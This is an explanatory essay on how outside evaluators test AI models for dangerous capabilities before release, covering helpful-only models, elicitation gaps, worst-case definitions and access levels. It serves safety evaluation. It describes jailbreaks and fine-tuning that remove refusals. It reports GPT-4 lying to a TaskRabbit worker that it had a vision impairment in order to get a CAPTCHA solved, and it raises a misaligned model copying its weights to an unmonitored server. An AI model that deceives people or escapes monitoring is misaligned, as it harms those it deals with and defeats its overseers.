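# Access for Outside Evaluators to Find and Bound an AI Model's Worst-Case Capabilities Before Release

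## How an AI model is tested before release, and by whom

Before releasing a new AI model, a developer (the company that trains it) usually tests whether the model could help someone do severe harm, for example by breaking into computer systems or by giving useful advice on biological weapons. Such an ability is called a dangerous capability. Developers do most of this testing themselves, but they have also let in outside evaluators, which are nonprofits, firms and government institutes that run their own tests and report what they find. What an evaluator can find depends heavily on what the developer hands over, because a developer makes several versions of a model before release, and they respond very differently to a dangerous request.

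### From weights to product

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. Developers guard and copy the full set of weights, and sell access to it. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights during training. It adjusts them slightly whenever the network makes a mistake, and repeats this until the output improves.

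The first and most expensive stage is pre-training, in which the developer trains the network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for policymakers, puts this stage at weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a broad range of information, including any dangerous material the developer failed to filter out of the data. It is awkward to use because it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. OpenAI noted in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that expert testers found it hard to elicit the behaviour they were looking for from the base version of GPT-4. The base model is therefore not necessarily the version that best shows a model's abilities.

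Post-training turns the base model into something people can work with. Developers train it further on examples of the answers they want (supervised fine-tuning) and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from people's judgements of which answer is better or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Developers use the same process to train the model to refuse certain requests, much as they train it to be polite.

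GPT-4 shows how safety training can change a model's answers. OpenAI compared an early version, which it had trained only to follow instructions, with the launch version, which it had also trained to be harmless. Both had the same pre-training. When asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, the early version began to list possible ways, while the launch version apologised and declined. OpenAI used the early version to discuss GPT-4's risks because, it said, that version reflected them with minimal safety measures in place.

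Early evidence suggests that much of a model's underlying ability remains after refusal training. In late 2024 the US and UK governments' testing institutes tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get around a model's safeguards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that publicly available jailbreaks worked in most cases and that the UK testers routinely got past the safeguards. A jailbreak teaches the model little, so the model must already have had most of the ability it showed. Testers have to establish separately whether its answers would have been much use to a criminal. Because ability can remain after refusal training, developers often keep a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful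 ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, Anthropic tested several helpful-only snapshots from different points in training, several snapshots with ordinary safety training, and the final release candidate.

Safety filters are classifiers, separate from the model, that screen what goes into it or what comes out and block what they flag. Because they are separate, a developer can switch them off for a test without changing the model's weights. Developers use filters as well as refusals for what the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes as defence-in-depth, so that a request that gets past one safeguard should meet another. Outside evaluators also test the filters themselves. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the two government institutes tested several iterations of the company's classifiers for weaknesses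 on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment.

Other additions make the model more capable. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, which helps them solve harder problems. Tools let a model search the web or run code. An agent scaffold is software that combines these and lets the model act over many steps. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, built a simple scaffold to test GPT-4. The model wrote a command, a program executed it and returned the result to the model, and the loop repeated. The model could also reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself.

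Such additions can change test results substantially. When the US institute gave the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet access to bioinformatic software, it answered biology research questions better than it did alone, and at times better than human experts. One of OpenAI's testers connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule database, a synthesis planner and a tool for checking what a chemical supplier sold. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the combined system found similar compounds that anyone could buy, and OpenAI said the same procedure could find alternatives to dangerous compounds.

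The public uses a product, which combines a model post-trained to refuse some requests with filters and the tools and scaffold that the company has chosen. ChatGPT is a product in this sense, and GPT-5 is one of the models inside it. An evaluator who tests only the product learns how it behaves while the safeguards hold, but may learn little about what the same weights could do in a different setup.

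### What a dangerous capability evaluation measures

A dangerous capability evaluation measures what a model can do, even if the model doesn't normally do it. Other evaluations test for bad behaviour, such as lying, or review a company's safety procedures. The two government institutes used four methods in 2024. They put questions to the model and graded the answers, mostly by machine. They gave it tasks to carry out as an agent in a simulated computer environment until it succeeded or ran out of steps. They had scientists watch it work and judge its strengths and weaknesses, and they had machine-learning experts try to break its safeguards (red-teaming).

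These methods produce scores, which must be compared with something to show whether a model is dangerous. The easiest comparison is with other models. On forty public hacking challenges, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.5% and the best earlier model solved 35%, a difference of one challenge. If the challenges are treated as independent draws, the standard error on a score of 35% is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 40), or about 7.5 percentage points, so the difference is too small to show which model is better. NIST warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error and that the comparisons served only to show relative improvement. Scoring no higher than an earlier model doesn't show that a model is safe, because the earlier model may also have been dangerous.

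A release decision needs a threshold, a level of capability above which the developer has said it will add protections or hold the model back. Developers write these thresholds down in safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the safety document published with the models, describes a wide range of pre-release tests run in line with that policy. But a threshold concerns harm in the world, which evaluators cannot test for directly, because they would have to do things like have a model help build a real weapon and see whether it works.

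Evaluators use easier tasks as stand-ins for the capabilities they are concerned about. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) studied whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves to new machines and adapt to obstacles. They gave the agents twelve tasks that were easier than actually doing all this. An agent that fails the easier tasks probably lacks the full capability, but an agent that passes may or may not have it, so someone has to build a harder test. The agents completed only the easiest of the twelve tasks, which counted as evidence that they were below the threshold for these capabilities.

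This reasoning is sound if a failure reflects the model's limits and not a flaw in the test. The second joint government evaluation, of OpenAI's o1, shows how easily that assumption can be wrong. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that the version under test had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, and they cautioned that a version better suited to tool use might score higher. Had they not noticed the problem, they would have recorded the model as weak. Getting a model to show its best performance on a task is called elicitation. When elicitation falls short, the result can be a false negative, in which the test misses a capability the model has.

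The same pair of evaluations contains a more puzzling example. In November 2024 the UK institute put the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 36% on "apprentice"-level hacking tasks, and the best of three comparison models at 29%. The December evaluation compared o1 with those same four models, and the best of the four now scored 46%, although NIST described the suite exactly as before (47 challenges, 15 of them public). The best score among the four on general reasoning tasks also rose, from 47% to 58%. The public summaries give no reason for these increases. Possible causes include a better scaffold, a revised set of tasks, or a newer snapshot of one of the models. The ten-point rise on the hacking tasks is larger than most of the differences between models in either evaluation.

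In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, says it is very difficult to learn much from a test about anything beyond its specific settings.

### The outside evaluators, and when they test

Five organisations recur in the literature on outside testing:

- METR, a US nonprofit that began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, measures how far AI agents can carry out long and difficult tasks on their own.
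- Apollo Research, which started in London, looks for scheming, meaning that a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend.
- SecureBio, a US nonprofit, specialises in biological risk and in whether models give useful help with dangerous laboratory work.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, went by the name UK AI Safety Institute until 2025; it evaluates cyber, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous capabilities and the strength of safeguards.
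- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of NIST in the Department of Commerce.

Government bodies can call on expertise that a nonprofit would struggle to hire. For the o1 tests, the National Security Agency helped the US institute on hacking and the National Institutes of Health helped on biology. Private evaluators bring methods the developer may not have thought of, but they often work at the developer's invitation. NPR describes an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest without uniform rules.

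Outside evaluators have usually tested models late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that until recently they often received the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) shortly before public release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

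Moving the tests earlier only partly solves the problem, because post-training continues almost until release and early evaluators examine a model that will still change. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and began bringing in outside experts that month. It ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before public release. If evaluators test a model only at that stage, there may be no time to fix what they find.

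### The first tests, 2023 and 2024

GPT-4 was also the subject of the first well-known outside test for dangerous capabilities. ARC's evaluation team, which later became METR, tested whether the model could replicate itself and gather resources without human help. The team had it try to carry out a phishing attack against a particular person, set up another language model on a new server, and hire people online for small jobs. In one case, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit to get a CAPTCHA (the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots) solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment.

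ARC found that the versions of GPT-4 it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on tasks of its choosing), and it never had the final version, which was better at solving problems and could take in longer texts. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that ARC would need both fine-tuning and the final version before anyone could reliably judge the launched model.

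ARC's team tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release in 2023, and announced public partnerships with both companies in *ARC Evals new report*. The team, since renamed METR, explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that the tests had been informal pilots and that nobody should regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. Outsiders had taken the tests and partnerships to mean that the large developers now had an auditor.

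In 2024, critics complained more sharply that, as far as anyone could tell from public information, METR had received no special access to an unreleased model since those pilots, and other evaluators had received very little. Developers did invite experts for red-teaming, but the critics thought this a poor substitute because a red-teamer might probe a model for about ten hours, while a specialist team might have spent thousands of hours building its test suite. They also wanted developers to disable each safeguard during a test or argue openly that users could not get past it, because otherwise the model's refusals would block testers even where they would not stop a skilled attacker.

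Google DeepMind gave outside groups several weeks with a pre-release version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them turn off its safety filters, although they could only query the model and not look inside it. Outside testing also required work from developers. Anthropic said that it had to provide significant science and engineering support when working with METR.

Governments then took on part of the testing. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as writing that the UK institute had tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed deals that allowed the US institute to examine their new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*.

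The joint evaluations of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of o1 came out of this arrangement. Each developer saw the findings before release, and the public saw them four weeks after release for Claude and about two weeks after for o1. The UK institute did not publish its biology results either time. Both institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. Access has since widened, and Charnock and colleagues record longer test periods and access to the chain of thought in some evaluations. Most recently, outside evaluators have worked inside the companies.

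## What counts as the worst case

A model's worst case is the highest level of dangerous performance that a stated actor could get from it with stated resources in a stated time. The actor matters because a person with a chat subscription and an intelligence service with a stolen copy of the weights could get very different things from the same model. Each score in the joint government evaluations records what one team got from a model in a limited time, but a release decision concerns what other people might get from it later.

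In symbols, let E(a, b, t) be the set of procedures that actor a could carry out with budget b in period t. A procedure may include prompts, tools, repeated attempts and further training. If s(m, e) is the score that model m reaches on a dangerous task under procedure e, the worst case is

W(m; a, b, t) = max s(m, e) over all e in E(a, b, t).

An evaluator tries some procedures for eliciting a capability and records the best score. The elicitation gap is the difference between that score and what a stronger effort could have obtained from the same model. Researchers can't measure the whole gap because nobody observes the worst-case score, W. They can only measure how much a later effort improved on an earlier one.

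In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) defined their adversary before they tested gpt-oss, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. The adversary had technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect data on harmful tasks, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. It could not build a comparable model from scratch. They set no time limit, which matters because nobody can recall the weights after release. But the description is specific enough that a critic can identify which real actors it leaves out.

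### Quantities that resemble the worst case

Average performance can be far below the worst case. If an agent breaks into a test server on 10% of attempts, an attacker who makes twenty independent attempts has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once. This calculation applies only where the attacker can tell success from failure and can easily try again after failing. These conditions often hold for hacking, but much less often for growing a pathogen.

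Propensity is what a model tends to do unprompted. A model may have no tendency to write malware but still write it well when asked. Propensities matter a great deal when a model acts on its own, but they matter less than its abilities when a person misuses it, because the person supplies the intention.

Performance behind safeguards is what the model does while its refusals and filters work. On one set of long-form biology questions, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version that Wallace and colleagues had trained to comply and to do well at biology beat the human experts. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) calls a model with safeguards in place "post-mitigation" and one that refuses nothing "pre-mitigation". Developers often train for helpfulness and refusal together, so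 a pre-mitigation version may never have existed during training. If it didn't, someone has to make a helpful-only version for the test.

Real-world harm depends on factors that a model test leaves out, such as the actor's motives, their laboratory skills, and what they could have done without the model. Test scores can also exaggerate the harm. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, point out that automated graders sometimes count an answer as a successful attack when it contains nothing usable. They also describe a June 2026 dispute that was largely about uplift, meaning how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with their other tools. That month, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to switch off two models for all customers. Anthropic understood the trigger to be a jailbreak that amounted to asking a model to read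 some code and fix its flaws, and it objected that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after its own researchers tested the safeguards.

### The actors, and the version to test for each

| Actor | What the actor can change | Version the evaluator must test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | The wording of requests | The product as sold, with its filters and tools |
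| Skilled user who gets past refusals | Wording, number of attempts, outside tools | The helpful-only model with filters off, for the ceiling; the product under attack, for the difficulty |
| Customer with fine-tuning rights | The weights, through the developer's interface | The released model after harmful fine-tuning through that interface |
| Thief who has the weights | Everything, in secret | A helpful-only model fine-tuned for the dangerous task, with strong tools and a budget like the thief's |
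| Anyone, once the weights are public | Everything, indefinitely | The same fine-tuned model, with a larger margin for later improvements |
| The model acting on its own | Its own strategy | The version that the company runs, with its real tools and permissions, and a fine-tuned version in case it holds back |

For an ordinary user, the evaluator should test the product itself, because this user will take a refusal as final. The test should include the tools that come with the product.

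A skilled user can try jailbreaks, or split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions and combine the answers. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 to approximate the most such a user could get. This is a sensible ceiling if the evaluator's prompts and tools are as good as the attacker's. It is probably higher than what most attackers achieve, because jailbreaks can make the answers worse. Riegler and colleagues cite experiments in which jailbreaking reduced accuracy on reasoning tasks by up to 92%.

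Customers who can fine-tune a model can train away its refusals. Developers usually screen the training data customers submit, but Bowen and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers got past the screening. They also report that Google's cloud service at the time let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro on any data. Charnock and colleagues therefore consider fine-tuning access most valuable to evaluators when users can also modify the model.

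Someone who steals a model doesn't have to get past its filters, which stay on the developer's servers. The thief's level of effort is harder to estimate. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a state, whose greatest abilities are classified. Evaluators who don't know how much effort a state would make can't tell whether their own was enough.

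Most people who can get published weights are less capable than a state, but there are many of them, they can build on one another's work, and the developer cannot withdraw the model. Wallace and colleagues therefore put extra emphasis on what gpt-oss added to the capabilities of models already available. They did not fine-tune the rival open models as they did gpt-oss, so they understated what those models could do and, if anything, overstated what gpt-oss added.

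The definition fits least well when the model acts on its own, because nobody is eliciting its performance. Barnett and Thiergart observe that for misuse, evaluators need to consider only what people can elicit, whereas a misaligned model might use abilities that no tester found. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* gives a less dramatic reason for the same worry, which is that a model may do better with inhuman strategies than by imitating the human demonstrations in its fine-tuning data. Even a very thorough test of what people can elicit may therefore miss some of the model's capabilities.

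### The argument for matching the actor's means

The case for giving evaluators deep access comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a release is acceptable depends on what the strongest relevant actor could obtain from the model.
2. A test shows only what this tester obtained.
3. A tester with fewer means than that actor cannot rule out what the actor could obtain.
4. Therefore, evaluators need at least the actor's means, with a margin.

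Some developers already accept something close to this conclusion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that requires elicitation resources to be "extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models". The framework scored 75% on this criterion. It lost marks partly because it did not specify what resources the developer assumed those actors have, so nobody can check whether the developer met its own standard.

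The word "relevant" is the difficulty in the first premise. A state with its own weapons scientists may find it easier to use them than to extract the same knowledge from a model. Barnett and Thiergart allow for this as long as models do not greatly exceed human abilities, but add that cheap automation could make even a weaker model worth a state's effort. So the actor who can elicit the most capability from a model may not gain the most from it. Testing at a strong actor's level covers what a novice could do with the model, because the strong actor could do all of it too, but it doesn't show which of them would become more dangerous. The premise is sound as a claim about capability, but a release decision also requires comparing the uplift each actor would get.

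The premise still applies if a developer bases its release decision on safeguards rather than on a lack of capability, because saying that the safeguards will hold is also a claim about what an actor could obtain. Evaluators would then be testing the safeguards.

The second premise is hard to dispute. If a model completes a task and the scoring is right, the model can do the task. If it fails, the cause may be the model or the way it was tested. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a tester can get a different score from an unchanged model, for example by eliciting its answers in another way or grading them more strictly. How far many failures can support a statistical bound is a separate question.

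The third premise is too simple because means do not lie on a single scale. An evaluator with a helpful-only model does not need the jailbreaker's skill or months of trial and error, because she can get the same answers without a jailbreak. She must match the performance the actor could reach, and she can make up for a shortage of time or staff with access that the actor lacks. Barnett and Thiergart similarly write that misuse testing requires evaluators to outperform attackers, and that safety-untrained models and fine-tuning may give evaluators the advantage they need.

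The premise would also matter less if extra effort seldom made much difference. METR (2024) tried to measure this by testing agents built on GPT-4 on 195 tasks that were not specifically dangerous. A simple agent completed 5% of them with the pre-trained model and 30% with the version that OpenAI had post-trained by June 2023. METR then added better tools and had the agent generate eight possible actions at each step and take the one that scored highest under a model trained on human ratings. This raised the score to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. The 30% and 38% scores each had a margin of error of about six points, so if the errors were independent, the true gain could be roughly zero to sixteen points.

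This result is some evidence that a competently post-trained model has few hidden capabilities, but METR did not consider it conclusive. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's restricted interface, and it expected substantial room for improvement. The agents tested also date from 2023. The result gives a tester with modest resources some reason for confidence when a model scores far below a threshold, but much less when it scores only ten points below.

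The three premises, if true, show only that somebody needs the actor's means, and the developer's own staff already have them. To conclude that outside evaluators need them too, we must add the premise that nobody should have to rely on the developer's word. That is reasonable, because the developer profits from the release. Bowen and colleagues found that outside evaluators, including METR and the UK institute, had mostly tested post-mitigation models. If so, nobody independent had checked most of the developers' claims about what their models could do without mitigations.

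The margin also needs its own justification. An evaluator with the same tools as an attacker may still miss a method the attacker finds, and attackers have longer to look. METR's example protocol adds a margin to cover improvements the developer makes between tests and improvements outsiders make, particularly if they steal the weights.

### Whether deep access overstates the risk

An evaluator with a helpful-only model, no filters and fine-tuning rights has a combination of access that customers of a closed model may never get. A high score under these conditions could lead a developer to delay a useful model or a regulator to restrict one that is quite safe in its released form. METR (2024) aimed to avoid this sort of error by writing a protocol that was not "overly conservative".

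The objection is a good reason not to publish the ceiling alone, but developers should still measure it, because the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results measure different things. Bowen and colleagues propose reporting both, and show how the two results together can change a decision. If the unprotected model has no dangerous capability, weak refusals are mainly a warning about the next model. If it has dangerous capabilities but refuses reliably, the developer may be able to sell access to it, but should not publish the weights and should guard them closely. If it has the capabilities and also complies with dangerous requests, it needs stronger safeguards before deployment.

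They tested this on four models. As a rough measure of capability, they used about 400 multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry, which models rarely refuse. They turned some of the questions into open requests, kept the 39 that a classifier judged unsafe, and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on capability, so a capability test alone would have rated them about equally dangerous. But o1 complied with 10–15% of the unsafe requests and GPT-4o with about half. With 39 requests, the standard error is at most eight percentage points, so the difference in compliance is probably real.

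The same study also shows how easily readers can overinterpret a capability score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%, and Bowen and colleagues suggest that with a limit of 60%, both might be safe even with public weights. They describe the scores as lower bounds because they had only the released models and had not fine-tuned them. The models' true capabilities could therefore exceed the limit even though their scores are below it. Bowen and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, not a safety assessment.

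If a model cannot do anything dangerous even without its safeguards, testing its refusals seems unnecessary for deciding whether to release that model. Bowen and colleagues argue that testing the safeguards is still useful because it shows whether they are likely to work on a later model that needs them. They concede that a helpful-only version made for testing is another dangerous thing to protect.

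### Three hard cases

If someone steals the weights of a closed model a year after release, even excellent filters become irrelevant, and the thief can train away the model's refusals. The post-mitigation tests may have accurately described the risk on release day, when the most capable attacker was a customer skilled at jailbreaking. Testing for the thief's worst case after the theft would be too late to inform the release, so the developer has to test for it beforehand or show that theft is unlikely for as long as the weights would be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers could show this in 2024, and cite expert opinion that determined states could already steal frontier weights. The sensible use of the pre-mitigation result here is to decide how well to guard the weights, even where the post-mitigation result is good enough to justify selling access.

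Better tools can also raise the worst case without any change to the weights. On the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. Barnett and Thiergart report that with a new scaffold from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. This gain is far larger than METR's eight points, probably because METR started from a working agent, while CyberSecEval 2 had made little effort at elicitation. Results also vary among good scaffolds. Riegler and colleagues cite a comparison in which the same model passed between 20% and 80% of 89 computer tasks, depending on which publicly ranked scaffold it used.

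An evaluator cannot test with tools that nobody has built, so she has to leave a margin for the gains they might bring. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* proposes expressing such gains as compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. If new tools were likely to bring a fivefold gain, the evaluator could ask how a model trained with five times the compute would score. According to the proposal's summary, the method involves a good deal of guesswork, and a factor measured on general tasks may not carry over to dangerous ones. The size of the margin depends partly on how long it has to last. For a closed model, that is until the next test, after which the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but for public weights it is as long as the model remains useful to anyone.

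The last case is a model that a company uses internally before release. Employees may run it with fewer filters than the public version will have and give it access to the company's code and computers. A malicious insider or the model itself could then cause harm before the release date. Barnett and Thiergart warn that training and internal use of a powerful, misaligned model could by themselves lead to a loss of control, for example if the model copied its weights to a server that nobody monitored. A test in the week before public release would come after months of exposure to that risk. To cover both the insider and the model, evaluators would have to test before internal use begins, on the version that employees will run and with the permissions it will have, and test again whenever the company extends those permissions.

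## Kinds and levels of access

A developer can give an outside evaluator anything from a chat window to a copy of the model's weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts kinds of access by how much of the system the evaluator can see. Later writers use the same terms, sometimes with different meanings, so it helps to look at what each kind of access lets an evaluator do.

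### What each kind of access adds

With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs to the model and studies the outputs. She can run question sets and agent tasks, and try jailbreaks by hand or with an automated search. Casper and colleagues argue that if she finds nothing dangerous, she cannot guarantee anything without further assumptions, because no finite number of queries covers all possible inputs. She has to guess which inputs matter, and such guesses have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden triggers that change how a model behaves.

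Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside. A common example is the set of probabilities from which the model picks its next token (a word or piece of a word). The model computes a score zᵢ, called a logit, for every token it could produce next, and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which sets how random the choice of token is. A black-box evaluator sees only the chosen token, while a grey-box evaluator can multiply the tokens' probabilities to find how likely a whole answer was. Suppose a model would give a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. Fifty samples have about a 0.5% chance of including it, but a grey-box evaluator who already knows which answer to look for can calculate its probability directly. She can also use the probabilities to guide an automated attack, by checking whether a small change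 to the prompt made the dangerous answer more likely.

White-box access is full access to the model's weights, its activations (the values that the network's units produce as they process an input) and its gradients, which show how a small change to an input or a weight would change the result. An attack program can use gradients to calculate how to improve a prompt, whereas a program with black-box access has to search for improvements. The evaluator can also run a latent-space attack, which alters the activations directly instead of the prompt and can expose behaviour that is very hard to trigger with text.

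An evaluator who can examine a model's internal states can also look for evidence that something is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adjust its answers to please conservative or liberal users. A black-box evaluator could only collect examples in which the model didn't do this. If a classifier could not tell from the model's internal states whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers in this way. They concede that such methods are imperfect and still under development.

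"Outside-the-box" access means information about how the developer made the model and will deploy it, such as code, training data and the results of internal tests. Evaluators could have it with or without access to the model's internals, so it is not a fourth level above white-box access. It lets them focus their tests on what the developer missed, and it can save them a lot of work. For example, fine-tuning usually depends on settings that take weeks or months of testing to get right, and the developer already has them.

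An evaluator can use white-box methods without having her own copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto" white-box access, in which she runs whatever analysis she likes on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights. According to them, this restriction rules out no analysis techniques, and it avoids the greatest risk of theft, which comes from copying.

Some researchers see more value in black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit and lists several advantages: queries are easy to repeat, they work on any model regardless of its inner design, and the results faithfully reflect how the system would behave in practice. The last advantage is smaller in a worst-case test, because the results reflect the version being tested and an attacker may be using a different one.

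Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed the research literature and interviewed AI researchers about the access they needed. They found that basic sampling was enough for many evaluations of the time, "preferably after dedicated fine-tuning". Evaluators would need more than query access to do that fine-tuning. The interviewees wanted future evaluations to go beyond behaviour but disagreed about how soon methods for reading a model's internals would be good enough.

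Black-box evaluators can also use attacks developed with white-box access to other models. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as gradient-based attacks on open models, which researchers then tried on the closed ones. Attackers can do the same, so black-box evaluators should at least include such attacks in their tests.

### Three dimensions and three levels

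A single scale from black-box to white-box access doesn't capture how long evaluators have or what they are told about the model. A developer could allow white-box access for two days, or a month of queries with no information about what it had already tested. Charnock and colleagues therefore separate model access, information about the model, and time. They divide the information into four types (training data, deployment configuration, internal evaluations and safety mitigations) and grade each as minimal, substantial or comprehensive.

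The grades of disclosure differ a lot in what they let an evaluator check. For internal evaluations, minimal disclosure may be only an assurance from the developer. When METR evaluated GPT-5, for example, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Asking for this attestation would have alerted METR to a conflict, but it did not let METR judge the quality of the internal tests. Substantial disclosure would add the methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals, and comprehensive disclosure would add the full reports and red-teaming transcripts.

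From these dimensions Charnock and colleagues build three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each includes everything in the level before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release; checkpoints from training; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; filters the evaluator can switch on and off | Fine-tuning on unfiltered custom data; choice of sampling algorithm; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | Full activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom loss function (the measure of error that training reduces); full access to the filters |
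| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; included dual-use topics; the document setting out intended behaviour; areas covered by fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing | Detailed breakdown of the contents; how the developer selected the data and what safety precautions it took |
| Deployment | The developer's standing instructions to the model; its tools and permissions | Non-public configurations for tools and data; sampling settings | Design of the agent scaffold, including how it filters outside sources |
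| Internal evaluations | Assertions about the tests, including conflicting results and elicitation techniques | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts; analyses of how well the safeguards work |
| Safety mitigations | List of mitigations; design and performance of the filters; refusal logic | Nothing | Filter thresholds; safety training data, including adversarial prompts; rules on employees' access |
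| Time | At least 20 business days | No change | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability where the release decision depends on the results, or cases where privacy-preserving tools make white-box access safe |

Even AL1, the lowest level, includes helpful-only versions of the model and filters that the evaluator can switch off, so evaluators should not have to work around refusals to measure what the model can do. Access to fine-tuning starts at AL2.

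This stretches the term "black-box" considerably, since it now covers querying either the finished product or a helpful-only version with the filters off. Casper and colleagues had listed the inability to study filters separately as a defect of black-box access, and AL1 largely removes that defect.

The classification of fine-tuning has also changed. Casper and colleagues classed it as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box access and require white-box access only for a custom loss function. If a report mentions only "grey-box access", readers can't tell whether anyone fine-tuned the model.

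The levels are also less uniform than their short descriptions suggest, so it is safer to read them as lists of permissions. Charnock and colleagues summarise AL1 as minimal information, but it includes the design and performance of the filters, which they elsewhere grade as substantial information. They summarise AL2 as substantial information, but it adds nothing on training data, because they knew of no company that had disclosed more.

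### How firm the levels are

Charnock and colleagues wrote the levels partly to interpret the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The Code calls for "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but warn that meeting either of the first two does not necessarily satisfy the Code.

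The case for including helpful-only versions in AL1 depends on an inference from the Code. The Code calls for developers to give outside evaluators the version with the fewest safety mitigations, along with its chain of thought, for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues reason that pre-release evaluators should likely get the same access, because the security risks and costs are probably similar. That is plausible, but a developer could reply that the drafters specified this access only for monitoring after release.

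The evidence that AL2 is already the state of the art is also thin. The precedents for its model access include OpenAI's fine-tuning service and its log-probability feature, both documented for customers. These show that the access is technically feasible, but not that any outside evaluator has had all of AL2 before a release. The fine-tuning service also screens training data, so it falls short of unfiltered fine-tuning. The precedents on safeguards are closer to AL2, since OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK and US institutes details such as the filters' architecture and scores. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no precedent for AL3, and the evidence for white-box methods came from open models.

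They acknowledge that they relied on public information, so companies may give evaluators more or less access than the levels imply. They also acknowledge that the Code can be read in other ways.

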